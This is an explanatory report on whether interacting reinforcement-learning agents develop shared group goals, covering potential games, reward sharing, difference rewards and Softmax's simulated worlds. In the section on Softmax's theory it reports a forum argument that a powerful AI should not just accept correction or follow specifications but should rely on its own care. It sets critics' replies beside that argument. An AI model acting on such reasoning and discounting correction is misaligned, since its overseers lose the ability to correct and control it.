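# Emergence of shared group goals among interacting reinforcement-learning agents

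## What a shared group goal could mean

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, usually a simulated one. They often end up dividing the work among themselves, and from outside they can look like a team with a purpose. In April 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment first, intelligence later*, made a stronger claim. It reported that in simulations by Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, small virtual agents tend to discover stable roles and to align toward a collective "greater whole". The post discloses that Softmax had funded its author's research.

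A reader soon complained in the comments that the post never defined alignment, and Softmax's wording can be read in more than one way. According to Softmax's *Align to flourish*, individuals in an interdependent group take on a shared goal, the flourishing of the group. A few lines later, the "we" of the cells in a body becomes an "I" with its own goals. In an interview excerpted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear speaks of peers who find their role in a greater whole and keep their individual identity. Many individuals having the same goal is different from the group becoming one individual with a goal, and a simulation could provide evidence for either without the other. It could also produce good teamwork without a shared goal in either sense, beyond what the programmer put there. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about how the agents learn and what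 earns them reward.

### Agents, policies and rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to obtain more reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, for example 1 when the agent picks up an apple and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. In current work that rule is usually a neural network, and learning consists of changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent learns to maximise its expected return, which counts later rewards as well as the next one:

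J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This procedure does not require the agent to represent a goal.

With several agents, the return of agent i depends on every agent's policy, so it is written J_i(π_i, π_₋i), where π_i is the agent's own policy and π_₋i is the policies of all the others. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays fixed, because the others keep learning. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player leans toward paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first then adapts to that, and the cycle can continue. The same mutual adjustment can also stabilise.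 The agents' policies may then fit one another closely, although each agent has only adapted to its surroundings, which include the other agents.

The designer chooses who receives the reward. An individual reward depends on what happens to one agent and goes to that agent alone. A team reward is a single number, computed from the group's result, that every member receives. In *ROMA*, a method for learning roles, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) write the team reward as r = R(s, a), where s is the state of the world and a is the joint action of all the agents. In reward sharing, which lies between the two, each agent keeps its own reward and also gets a fixed fraction of the others' rewards.

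Individual rewards often produce a general-sum game, in which the agents' interests may be neither fully opposed nor fully shared. Learning in such a game may settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. A familiar example is the social dilemma, where each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all worse off if all make it, as when fishing boats each take a little more from a shrinking stock.

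Sharing a reward is different from sharing network weights. To save computation, researchers often have all the agents run one policy network and update it with everyone's experience. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) does this for five game characters and adds a signal that indicates which agent is acting. Without such identifiers, according to *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents' policies become fully symmetric. Two agents may still act differently because they stand in different places and see different things, but if they swapped places they would swap behaviour too. With an identifier, or some other lasting difference in the agents' inputs, a single network can learn several specialities. Wang and colleagues doubt that it can learn very many. Their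 example is Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin takes up to eighteen tasks and a single policy would have to learn them all.

Agents that share weights do not necessarily share a goal. For example, a chess program that trains against itself can use the same network to play both sides, but each side is rewarded for beating the other.

### What counts as a role

An agent has a role when its behaviour differs lastingly from that of the other agents in a way that complements what they do. An agent that circles left because of an accident in its training has no role, because its circling doesn't complement the others' behaviour. Wang and colleagues define a role more loosely, as a comprehensive pattern of behaviour that is often specialised in some tasks. Biologists use a related concept, division of labour, which Fewell and Bronstein (2025), in *Mutualism and division of labour*, define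 as non-random specialisation of different individuals on different tasks. They treat it as a matter of degree and include both permanent castes and temporary specialisation, such as a bee that collects only pollen for a while.

A stable role must at least persist over time. In ROMA, an agent's role depends on what the agent currently observes, so the role adapts to circumstances but may also change from one moment to the next, which makes learning unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that favours roles an observer could identify from the agent's long-term behaviour.

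Restarts are a harder test. A researcher can reset the world and keep the trained agents. If an agent then guards in one run and forages in the next, and nothing in its surroundings explains the change, its role does not outlast a run. The researcher can also restart training from new random weights. If the same division of labour returns, even with different agents in each role, the environment and the rewards favour it. If it does not, the first arrangement may have been luck, or one of several that would have worked equally well.

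A researcher can also test whether the group recovers from a disturbance, for example by removing the only guard and seeing whether another agent starts guarding. Honey bees show a similar kind of recovery. *Building Resilient Healthcare Teams* explains that when foragers or guards run short, nurse bees can speed up their own development and take over the work early. A different individual then fills the role, so a study of stability has to track the role and its holder separately.

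Even a role that passes all these tests is weak evidence of a shared goal. When foragers disappear, food runs short, and a remaining agent may switch to foraging simply because it now earns more that way than from its previous task. Fewell and Bronstein stress that division of labour is not automatically beneficial, that it can emerge from social interaction without selection for it, and that coercion can produce it. Cooperation also does not require specialists. In the purple-crowned fairy wren, breeders and subordinates share tasks equally. Inferring a "greater whole" from "stable roles" therefore requires separate evidence, and the evidence needed depends on which kind of shared goal is being claimed.

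### Four senses of a shared goal

An *assigned group goal* is a group objective that the designer wrote into the reward. For example, every robot in a warehouse receives a point whenever any robot completes an order. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes the general problem, in which the designer starts with a "world utility", a function that rates the history of the whole system, and looks for private utilities that lead the agents pursuing them to raise the world utility. The private utilities can differ from the world utility, so a designer can build in a group goal through individual rewards. We can identify an assigned group goal before any agent acts by reading the reward function and the designer's reasons for it, but this doesn't show whether the agents learn to pursue that goal.

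An *incidental group outcome* is a result that is good for the group but arises because each agent acts for its own benefit. Foragers that earn reward only for their own apples may spread out because crowded patches yield less to each, and they then cover the field as evenly as if they had planned to. In the selfish herd, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1971, prey animals bunch together because each tries to put others between itself and the predator. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point about capitalist economies. An outside observer may declare gross domestic product to be the world utility, but the people in the economy pursue their own ends.

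One can distinguish an assigned group goal from an incidental outcome by holding one agent's own results fixed while improving those of the other agents. If the first agent's reward rises, the group's result is part of what it is rewarded for. If its reward stays the same, the good group result is probably incidental. However, a designer who tried different individual rewards until one produced teamwork has still steered the agents toward a group objective, and this can be learned only from the history of the experiment.

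An *adopted group goal* is a group result that agents pursue even when doing so does not increase their own reward. For example, an agent rewarded only for the apples it collects might give up a harvest to free a trapped agent it will never meet again. If the other agent could later return the help, freeing it would be a way to gain individually after a delay. Researchers can distinguish an adopted goal from an incidental outcome by observing how agents behave when their interests conflict with the group's, as in a social dilemma. This test does not work under a full team reward, because agents are then rewarded for the group's result in every situation.

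It is not obvious how a reinforcement-learning agent could come to have such a goal. Training moves the policy toward whatever earns reward, so a readiness to help at a net loss of reward should tend to fade as the agent keeps learning. Situations that training did not cover are a more promising place to look, because the policy may carry over something it learned when helping was rewarded. But there the observer has to rule out habit. An agent that opens a gate for the others out of habit will keep opening it after they stop needing it, while an agent that pursues the group's result will stop and do whatever now helps. *Alignment first, intelligence later* quotes a criterion of this type from a 2022 DeepMind paper, which defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A stricter criterion, presented as "our view" in a reply under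 the post, requires an agent to have a stable model of itself as part of a larger whole and to care whether that whole survives.

A *group-level agent* is a group whose behaviour as a whole is best explained by a goal of the group, such as a company that keeps seeking profit after its entire staff has changed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account of such groups in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they set out general requirements for agency and argue that companies, trade unions, governments and churches can meet them. On their account, an agent must have representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It must also be able to act on its environment on the basis of both. These conditions are necessary and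 jointly sufficient, so an agent does not need a brain.

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that talk of an organisation's beliefs and goals can be more than shorthand for what its managers want. If we cannot explain an organised group's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we have a provisional reason to think it is an agent, just as we have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because explanations in physics require them. This does not apply to every group that acts together. In List's view, workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, remain individual agents even if they share certain intentions. Such villagers could have an adopted group goal and still form no group-level agent. Conversely, the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about what the group should aim for.

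A group can hold an attitude that none of its members hold. Suppose three agents agree that they should go north only if there is food there, the path is clear and they have enough energy to return, but each doubts a different condition.

| | Food in the north? | Path clear? | Enough energy? | Go north? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | yes | no |
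| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A group that votes only on the three conditions and acts on the results will go north, even though every member would have stayed. List cites formal results that underlie such cases. The members' attitudes may determine the group's attitudes as a whole, but the group's view on a particular question need not follow from the members' views on that question. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea to groups of AI agents, such as fully automated corporations, which might have representational and motivational states distinct from those of their member agents.

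One can try to distinguish a group-level agent from a set of agents that have adopted a group goal by predicting the group's next move from what each member wants and believes. In the example above, counting the members' own conclusions gives the wrong answer. One can also replace the members with others that have different aims, keep the organisation the same, and see whether the group still pursues the same end. Evidence of new abilities cannot replace these tests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes a group's emergent goals from its emergent capabilities. For example, three robots that can together lift a beam none of them could lift alone have gained only a capability.

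Researchers disagree about how much successful prediction proves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List regards such success as good evidence, but not proof, that the three conditions hold. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take a behavioural view closer to Dennett's. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They illustrate this with the actor-critic, a standard design for a single learning program. The critic learns to predict reward accurately, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part maximises the true reward, but the two together effectively do.

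Jørgensen and colleagues warn that anything counts as a rational agent if an observer may assign it a constant goal, one that every outcome satisfies equally well, because no action could then be a mistake. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for cases where the behaviour also changes with the circumstances. A group that behaves the same way whatever an experimenter changes around it fails that condition, even if its roles are very stable.

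## When separate rewards add up to one group objective

Two agents live beside a river that waters an orchard. In every round, each agent either cleans the river or eats apples. If one cleans while the other eats, the cleaner gets 1 and the eater gets 4. If both clean, each gets 1. If both eat, the river clogs, no apples grow and each gets 0. These rewards are individual, and no reward is defined for the pair. This is a simplified version of Cleanup, a grid world in which researchers study larger groups facing the same choice.

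If its partner cleans, an agent earns 4 by eating and 1 by cleaning. If its partner eats, it earns 1 by cleaning and 0 by eating. So when one agent cleans and the other eats, neither can gain by switching, and both ways of splitting the work are Nash equilibria.

In the one other equilibrium, each agent cleans at random a quarter of the time. Eating then earns an average reward of 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as cleaning. Learning tends to push the agents away from this balance. If agent A cleans slightly more often, B gets more reward from eating than from cleaning, so B learns to clean less. A then gets more reward from cleaning than from eating, so A learns to clean more, and the difference grows until A always cleans and B always eats.

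Two selfish learners therefore settle into different roles. Starting weights and chance determine which agent becomes the cleaner. If training is restarted, the split should return, perhaps with the agents swapped. An exception is a pair of agents that share one network, see the same things, and have no identifier to tell them apart. They cannot learn different behavior, so each ends up cleaning a quarter of the time. Together they earn 2 per round, compared with the 5 they would earn by splitting the roles.

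Now suppose cleaning alone is hard work, so a lone cleaner gets −1 instead of 1. Eating still earns more than cleaning when the partner cleans (4 against 1), and now also when the partner eats (0 against −1). Both agents therefore learn to eat. Each gets 0, although together they would earn 3 if one of them cleaned, which makes this a social dilemma. The learning rule is the same in both games, so the roles disappear only because that one payoff changed.

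### The function the agents climb

In both games the agents behave as if they were jointly maximising something. The economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley made this precise in 1996 with the concept of a potential game. A game is an exact potential game if there is one function Φ of everybody's actions such that, whenever a single agent i changes its action from a_i to a_i′ and the others keep theirs, its reward u_i changes by exactly as much as Φ:

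u_i(a_i′, a_₋i) − u_i(a_i, a_₋i) = Φ(a_i′, a_₋i) − Φ(a_i, a_₋i)

Only differences in Φ matter, so we can set Φ to 0 when both agents clean. If one agent switches to eating, its reward rises from 1 to 4, so Φ must be 3 when one eats and the other cleans. The value of Φ when both eat depends on the reward for cleaning alone. If that reward is 1, the remaining cleaner's reward falls from 1 to 0 when it switches to eating, so Φ is 3 − 1 = 2. If it is −1, the remaining cleaner's reward rises from −1 to 0, so Φ is 3 + 1 = 4.

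| | Cheap cleaning: rewards | Φ | Total | Costly cleaning: rewards | Φ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One cleans, one eats | 1 and 4 | 3 | 5 | −1 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both eat | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 0 |

Which agent switches first doesn't matter, because the game treats them alike. Many games fail this check. If one agent gains by standing where the other stands and the other gains by standing elsewhere, they can take turns moving until both are back where they started, with each agent gaining from every move it makes. Φ would have to rise with every move and still return to its starting value, which is impossible, so no potential exists.

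When a game has a potential function Φ, an agent that increases its own reward by changing its action also increases Φ. If the agents change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain by it, they therefore increase a shared function that none of them was given as an objective. Because the number of action combinations is finite, the changes must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

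That function, Φ, need not be the group's total reward. When cleaning sacrifices little reward, Φ and the total are highest in the same place, but Φ is higher when both agents eat than when both clean, while the total is higher when both clean. When cleaning sacrifices a lot of reward, Φ is highest exactly where the total is lowest.

We can see why by splitting each agent's reward into Φ plus a remainder. In an exact potential game, the remainder depends only on what the others do. For costly cleaning, it is 1 when the partner cleans and −4 when the partner eats, so the partner's choice makes a 5-point difference to each agent that does not appear in Φ. The agent cannot affect those points by its own action, so they do not influence what it learns. *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) turns this split into a general test. It breaks a game into component games,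 each with its own set of "active" players whose choices influence the payoffs. The original game has a potential if and only if all the active players in every component have identical payoffs. The potential is then the sum of these shared payoffs.

An observer who knew Φ could predict where the pair will end up by treating it as a single agent that maximises Φ. On a behavioural view of group agency, this would be some evidence for a group-level agent. But when the penalty for cleaning is high, the goal ascribed to that agent would be a clogged river and an empty orchard, which is bad for the group. The good result when the penalty is low is an incidental group outcome, and the same kind of learning produces both results.

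Two agents may not reach an equilibrium even when it is the better one for both. Suppose a log blocks the river and it takes two to lift it. If both lift, each gets 5. An agent that lifts alone gets 0, and an agent that leaves the log alone gets 3 whatever its partner does. We set Φ to 0 when neither lifts. From there, the first agent to lift loses 3 and the second gains 2, so Φ is −1 when both lift. The potential is therefore higher when neither lifts, although that equilibrium is worse for both. Lifting is also riskier, since it gives a higher expected reward only if the partner lifts more than 60 per cent of the time. Garrido-Merchán's monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that noisy independent learning selects the less risky equilibrium in such cases.

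### Worlds that change as the agents act

In the simulations this report covers, an agent's action also affects later rounds. For example, a river that nobody cleans today is dirtier tomorrow. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to such simulations. In a Markov potential game, the equation for Φ holds from every starting state, with policies in place of actions and expected returns in place of immediate rewards.

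In these games, independent learning provably reaches a policy profile from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Each agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases its own return, and all agents do so at once. Because a change in one agent's policy affects its return and Φ identically, these separate steps amount to gradient ascent on Φ. Reaching such a profile takes on the order of 1/ε² steps if the agents know the exact direction of improvement. If they must estimate the direction from experience, the bound is on the order of 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

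Later work has improved on this with the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that this variant converges for sufficiently small steps, and reports that it was faster than the ordinary method in two experimental settings. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of steps to the order of 1/ε, the same as for a single agent, provided the policies are evaluated exactly. However, the equilibrium that agents reach may not be the best one. Leonardos and colleagues point out that their agents may stop at a point that does not maximise Φ.

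It is also hard to tell whether a changing world has a potential, because the agents can play a potential game in every state without the whole game being a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example, which we can adapt to the river. A sluice gate sends the water either to A's orchard or to B's, and the agent with the water gets 2 per round. The gate switches whenever exactly one agent pushes its lever. In any single round the agents' actions don't affect the rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But their actions do affect later rewards. When the water is flowing to A, A gains by doing the same as B with its lever, and B gains by doing the opposite, so each agent can exploit any fixed choice the other makes. This game therefore has no equilibrium without randomness, and since every Markov potential game has at least one, it is not a Markov potential game.

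A game is a Markov potential game if all agents receive the same reward, or if every state is a potential game and the agents cannot influence how the state changes. Games in which agents with separate rewards clean and clog a shared river meet neither condition, so each must be checked for a potential. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) cites a recent result that potential structure is restrictive when every agent reacts to the full state, and less so when the agents' dynamics and information are separate. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) rely on this kind of separation in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*. They prove convergence for agents that see only part of their situation and do not communicate. Their proof requires each agent's state to evolve independently of what the others do, so that agents affect one another only through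 their rewards, and a shared river does not meet this condition either.

### Where convergence fails

Small steps are essential even when a potential exists. Suppose both agents in the earlier example with the small cleaning penalty switch at the same time to whatever would have been best in the last round. If both were eating, both now clean. Each would then have earned more by eating, so both go back to eating. Φ alternates between 2 and 0 and never reaches 3.

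Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that agents using a common learning rule can fail to converge. Each agent keeps a probability for every action and, after each round, shrinks the probabilities of costly actions. In the simplest case, two agents choose between two identical resources, and sharing one costs more than using it alone. With very large steps, the agents end up in a two-step cycle from infinitely many starting points. When the resources differ, the behaviour can become chaotic. A slightly different version of the rule, in which the shrinking factor falls linearly with cost instead of exponentially, always converges. A follow-up, *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), showed that chaos arises in every game of this kind with two agents and two strategies once the learning rate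 is large enough.

Much less is certain about games without a potential. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that no learning process can be guaranteed to lead to the Nash equilibria in every game. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) have since narrowed this result in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that the 2022 proof uses an unusual, "degenerate" game and a demanding definition of convergence, and they describe processes that do reach equilibrium in all non-degenerate games. But computing a single step of these processes is intractable under standard assumptions, and they conjecture that the same is true of every process that always reaches equilibrium. Nobody has found a tractable one in seven decades of attempts. Existing convergence guarantees mostly cover special classes, such as potential games and two-player games in which one side's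 gain is the other's loss.

If selfish agents in a complicated simulation settle into stable roles, their game may have a potential function, but we cannot assume so. The stability could also depend on the step size or the starting point.

### Sharing rewards

A designer who wants a cleaner even when cleaning is costly can use reward sharing and add w times the partner's reward to each agent's own. A lone cleaner now receives −1 + 4w, and it would receive 0 if it gave up and both agents ate. It therefore keeps cleaning once

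4w > 1

that is, once w exceeds ¼. The eater receives 4 − w, and would receive 1 + w if it joined in the cleaning, so at any w up to 1 it goes on eating. The two split-role equilibria are back.

With sharing, the potential Φ is still 0 when both agents clean, but it is 3 − 2w when one cleans and the other eats, and 4 − 6w when both eat. The last two are equal at w = ¼, and above that the split has the higher potential. At w = 1 the three values are 0, 1 and −2, which are the group totals of 2, 3 and 0 with 2 subtracted from each. Each agent then receives the group's total, so any change that increases Φ increases the group's welfare by the same amount.

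The condition for the lone cleaner has the form of Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour an act that costs the actor c and benefits a relative by b if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two, ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. Here c is 1, b is 4 and w takes the place of r. Agents that valued each other's rewards as full siblings would keep the river clean, while "cousins" would let it clog. Softmax builds on the same analogy with its kinship rewards.

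The analogy with Hamilton's rule is limited because the designer of a simulation chooses w, whereas no one has to choose relatedness, which reflects the chance that two animals carry copies of the same gene. The designer's choice makes the partner's harvest part of the agent's reward, so a lone cleaner that seems to work at a loss is maximising its reward. It is pursuing, at least in part, a group goal that it was assigned, so its behaviour is not evidence that it has adopted one.

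*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how much sharing a dilemma requires by the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep with the dilemma still resolved. Players give the rest away, so a weight of w corresponds to keeping 1/(1 + w). The limit is four fifths for our lone cleaner and three quarters in one two-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. With more players, it can matter who shares with whom. In two three-player dilemmas, players who all share in the same way can keep at most three fifths. In one of these, a transfer scheme tailored to the game lets every player keep at least three quarters, but in the other no scheme does better than three fifths. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the approach to worlds with changing states. It fixes the shares in advance,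 because letting agents decide on transfers as they go would require specifying transfers for every combination of actions in every state.

### Designing rewards for a group objective

Reward sharing starts from the individual rewards and mixes them. Wolpert and Tumer instead start with the world utility G and look for private utilities that serve it. Their traffic example shows why private utilities can add up to G and still fail to serve it. Suppose each driver wants to arrive quickly and G is the sum of the drivers' private utilities. Anything that helped every driver would raise G, but drivers who each pursue their own speed still end up in a traffic jam. The same problem arises when cleaning lowers the cleaner's own reward.

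They look for private utilities with two properties. A system is *factored* if, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed, any change by one agent that raises its own utility also raises G. This is similar to having G as the potential, but looser, because the changes only have to agree in direction, not size. A private utility is *learnable* if its value depends strongly on the agent's own behaviour compared with everyone else's.

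A team reward is factored, since every agent receives G itself, but it is hard to learn from in a large group. Suppose fifty pairs play the costly-cleaning game side by side and every agent receives the total of all hundred rewards. While the agents are still choosing at random, the other forty-nine pairs make this total vary with a standard deviation of about 8.6. An agent's own choice changes the total by only 1 or 3, so the agent would need many rounds to find out whether its cleaning helped.

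Wolpert and Tumer's solution is a reward that they named the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. It is now usually called the difference reward:

D_i = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

Suppose an agent alone gets −1 if it cleans and 0 if it eats. In the costly-cleaning game, an agent whose partner eats then receives 3 − 0 = 3 for cleaning and 0 for eating. An agent whose partner cleans receives 3 − (−1) = 4 for eating and 2 − (−1) = 3 for cleaning. One agent therefore cleans and the other eats, and the cleaner's reward is no longer negative. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in its behaviour changes D_i and G by the same amount. The difference reward therefore makes G an exact potential. In the group of fifty pairs, the other forty-nine pairs contribute equally to G and the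 subtracted term, so their contributions cancel and most of the noise disappears.

The designer can compute the second term from the history that actually occurred. Wolpert and Tumer set everything the agent could have affected to a fixed value, such as zero, and apply G to the result, even if such a history could never occur. This requires knowing G and what the agent can affect, but not a model of how the world would have developed without the agent. In general, a reward cannot be perfectly factored and perfectly learnable at once. If G is the product of two agents' numbers, for example, a perfectly learnable reward would depend only on an agent's own number, but whether raising that number increases G depends on the sign of the other agent's number.

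Garrido-Merchán pairs the counterfactual baseline, which reinforcement-learning researchers use to separate one agent's contribution from the rest, with a closely related idea from economics, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves transfer. Under this payment rule from auction theory, each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others.

Two agents with difference rewards may receive different amounts in the same round, but the designer computes both from the group's result. They therefore have an assigned group goal, as agents with a team reward do.

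Even a well-chosen reward of this kind does not guarantee the best outcome. Wolpert and Tumer note that the Nash equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of G, which may be far from the global maximum. When neither agent lifts the log, their total is 6. If one starts to lift, the total drops to 3, and it rises to 10 only if the other joins. The first to lift would therefore lose 3 under a difference reward. Reward sharing does not help either, whatever the value of w, because the first lifter still gives up 3 of its own reward and its partner gains nothing.

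## Softmax's simulations and the theory of organic alignment

With difference rewards, a designer decides what is good for the group and rewards each agent for its contribution. Softmax wants agents to come to care about the group by living in it. The company calls this process organic alignment and has built simulated worlds and public competitions to study it.

### The theory

According to Softmax, all alignment between individuals consists of shared fundamental goals. Individuals that depend on one another can come to share one such goal, the flourishing of their group. The company's main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells have very different day-to-day goals but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy. Specialisation makes the cells more dependent on one another, since a liver cell cannot move the body towards food and a muscle cell cannot clean the blood.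 Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families, guilds, nations and trees linked by underground fungi, although ecologists dispute how much such trees help one another.

Softmax hopes to repeat the process at increasingly large scales. Agents would first align in small groups. Each group would then act as a larger, more capable agent, and the behaviour of several groups would become the training environment for the next round. For example, four agents might learn to run a farm together, and several farms could then learn to run a market, with each farm acting as one participant. After enough rounds, Softmax expects the agents to be able to align with humans.

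Besides teamwork, this plan requires the four farmers to have an adopted group goal, because on Softmax's theory they take on the farm's flourishing as an end. It also requires the farm to be a group-level agent, because a farm without goals of its own has none to share with its neighbours.

Softmax contrasts its approach with "hierarchical alignment", its term for the steering and control it sees at most AI labs. Developers there decide what counts as good behaviour, such as obeying a certain person or following a list of rules, and train the system to comply. Softmax objects that this works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely the smarter the system is. Control would then work best on the weak systems that need it least. An organically aligned agent should instead get better at aligning itself as it gets smarter.

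One forum commenter wanted AIs that accept correction and follow a specification precisely, and could not see how training in simulated worlds would produce them. Someone defending Softmax's view replied that it would not, and that this was intentional. They argued that any fixed specification of goodness is only a model of goodness, and that a very powerful AI will meet situations where the model fails. They also argued that an AI that simply does what its owner wants is no safer in the long run, because the owner will eventually want something bad or phrase a command badly. They concluded that the only stable outcome is an AI that chooses to care about people.

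In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay published by Softmax, Agarwal (2026) develops the point with a comparison to marriage. A couple who stayed loyal only to their vows as they first understood them would fail at marriage, because people change. Agarwal accepts that it matters whether an AI obeys its user or lets its operator shut it down, but also wants the AI to stay open to correction by a network of people and institutions whose values keep changing.

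Another critic doubted that the two approaches differ as much as Softmax suggests. Some AI labs plan to have AI systems help people supervise more capable ones, and that too is a continuing process in which smarter systems could get better at alignment. The critic also suspected that organic alignment only reduces the designer's influence. Softmax's simulations partly support this, since their designers choose both the world and the rewards.

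### Metta, a grid world with relatives

Softmax's open-source project *Metta AI* provides the grid world for this research. Agents see only the squares near them. They collect diamonds and turn them into energy at charging stations, which they can then use at a "heart altar" to get reward. Every action uses energy, so agents have to ration it. An agent can attack another, which freezes the victim for a while and lets the attacker steal its resources. Shields absorb attacks but drain energy. Agents can also give each other energy or resources and communicate with markers.

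A single agent can carry out every step from diamond to reward, so the agents don't need one another the way liver and muscle cells do. Much of the reason to cooperate therefore has to come from kinship scores, which imitate family bonds through shared rewards. The designers can draw a random score for each pair of agents, make all members of a team equally related, or build larger families and clans. If a score of ½ means that an agent receives half of what its relative earns, the agent gains by giving energy away whenever the relative can earn more than twice as much reward with that energy as the agent could.

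The project's developers hypothesize that social dynamics "akin to love in biological systems" are crucial for cooperative AI. They expect agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. They think this mixture will keep rewarding greater intelligence, whereas purely competitive games often settle into an equilibrium that agents have little reason to leave. They also plan to add mate selection, in which agents would give something up to share future rewards with a chosen partner.

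As with any reward sharing, agents that feed their relatives are pursuing a goal that the designer assigned. But a researcher could also use the kinship scores to look for an adopted goal, by training two agents as close relatives, setting their score to zero, and checking whether one still gives the other energy. To rule out habit, the researcher could then give the second agent plenty of energy and have a third agent attack it. If the first agent cared about its former relative, it should stop handing over energy and try to freeze the attacker. The project's documentation describes no such test and contains no training results.

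### Cogs vs Clips

Softmax's other main environment, Cogs vs Clips, makes agents depend much more on one another. In the version described in Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, agents called Cogs live on an asteroid and produce HEARTs, which their colony needs to make more Cogs. They gather resources, manage energy, operate assembly machines together and win back facilities from a hostile swarm, the Clips. They can communicate only by moving and showing emotes, such as a heart or a pair of circling arrows. Nobody tells them what an emote means, so they must rely on conventions learned in training or work out new ones during the game. The team receives a collective score.

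Softmax's *CoGames* documents a variant called CogsGuard, in which teams capture and defend junctions on a map while the Clips, here controlled by the game, try to expand. An agent gets its role by picking up equipment at a "gear station". Miners supply resources. Aligners capture neutral junctions, using one heart and one unit of "influence" for each. Scramblers use one heart to disrupt enemy junctions so that Aligners can capture them. The fourth role is the Scout. No role can succeed alone, and at every time step the agents receive reward in proportion to the territory controlled.

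If a trained team splits into Miners and Aligners, it is following a division of labour that the designers built in by creating the roles and making them depend on one another. The agents still have to learn which equipment to pick up, given what their teammates are carrying and their limited view of the map. A team that keeps a workable mix after losing its only Miner has learned something useful about allocating roles, but it is still pursuing an assigned group goal, because the reward comes from holding territory.

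According to Softmax, success at Cogs vs Clips requires "theory of mind, shared purpose, and collective intelligence in action". Yet the starter policy it gives newcomers to submit to the league is a scripted agent, which follows rules a programmer wrote. A script with the rule "if no teammate nearby has mining gear, fetch some" could be a good teammate by adapting to what the others do, without having learned to want anything for the team.

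### Scoring a teammate

A mediocre agent can win a team game because its teammates are excellent. The Alignment League Benchmark deals with this by drawing teams at random from a pool of submitted policies and recording how teams do with and without a particular one. Its main measure is Value Over Replacement Policy, or VORP, a name adapted from baseball statistics:

VORP = average score with the candidate − average score of teams drawn only from the rest of the pool

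If teams average 46 points with the candidate and 40 without it, its VORP is +6. A negative value means teams do worse with the candidate.

A candidate's VORP depends on the other policies in the pool. Suppose teams have two members and score 10 if one mines while the other captures junctions, and 0 otherwise. If 80 per cent of the policies in the pool always mine and the rest always capture, a random pair has the right mix 32 per cent of the time and averages 3.2 points. A candidate that always mines is paired with a capturing policy only 20 per cent of the time, so it averages 2 points and has a VORP of −1.2. In a pool with the opposite proportions, the same candidate averages 8 points.

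| Candidate | VORP if 80% of the pool mines | VORP if 20% of the pool mines |
|---|---|---|
| Always mines | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Always captures | +4.8 | −1.2 |
| Does whatever its partner does not | +6.8 | +6.8 |

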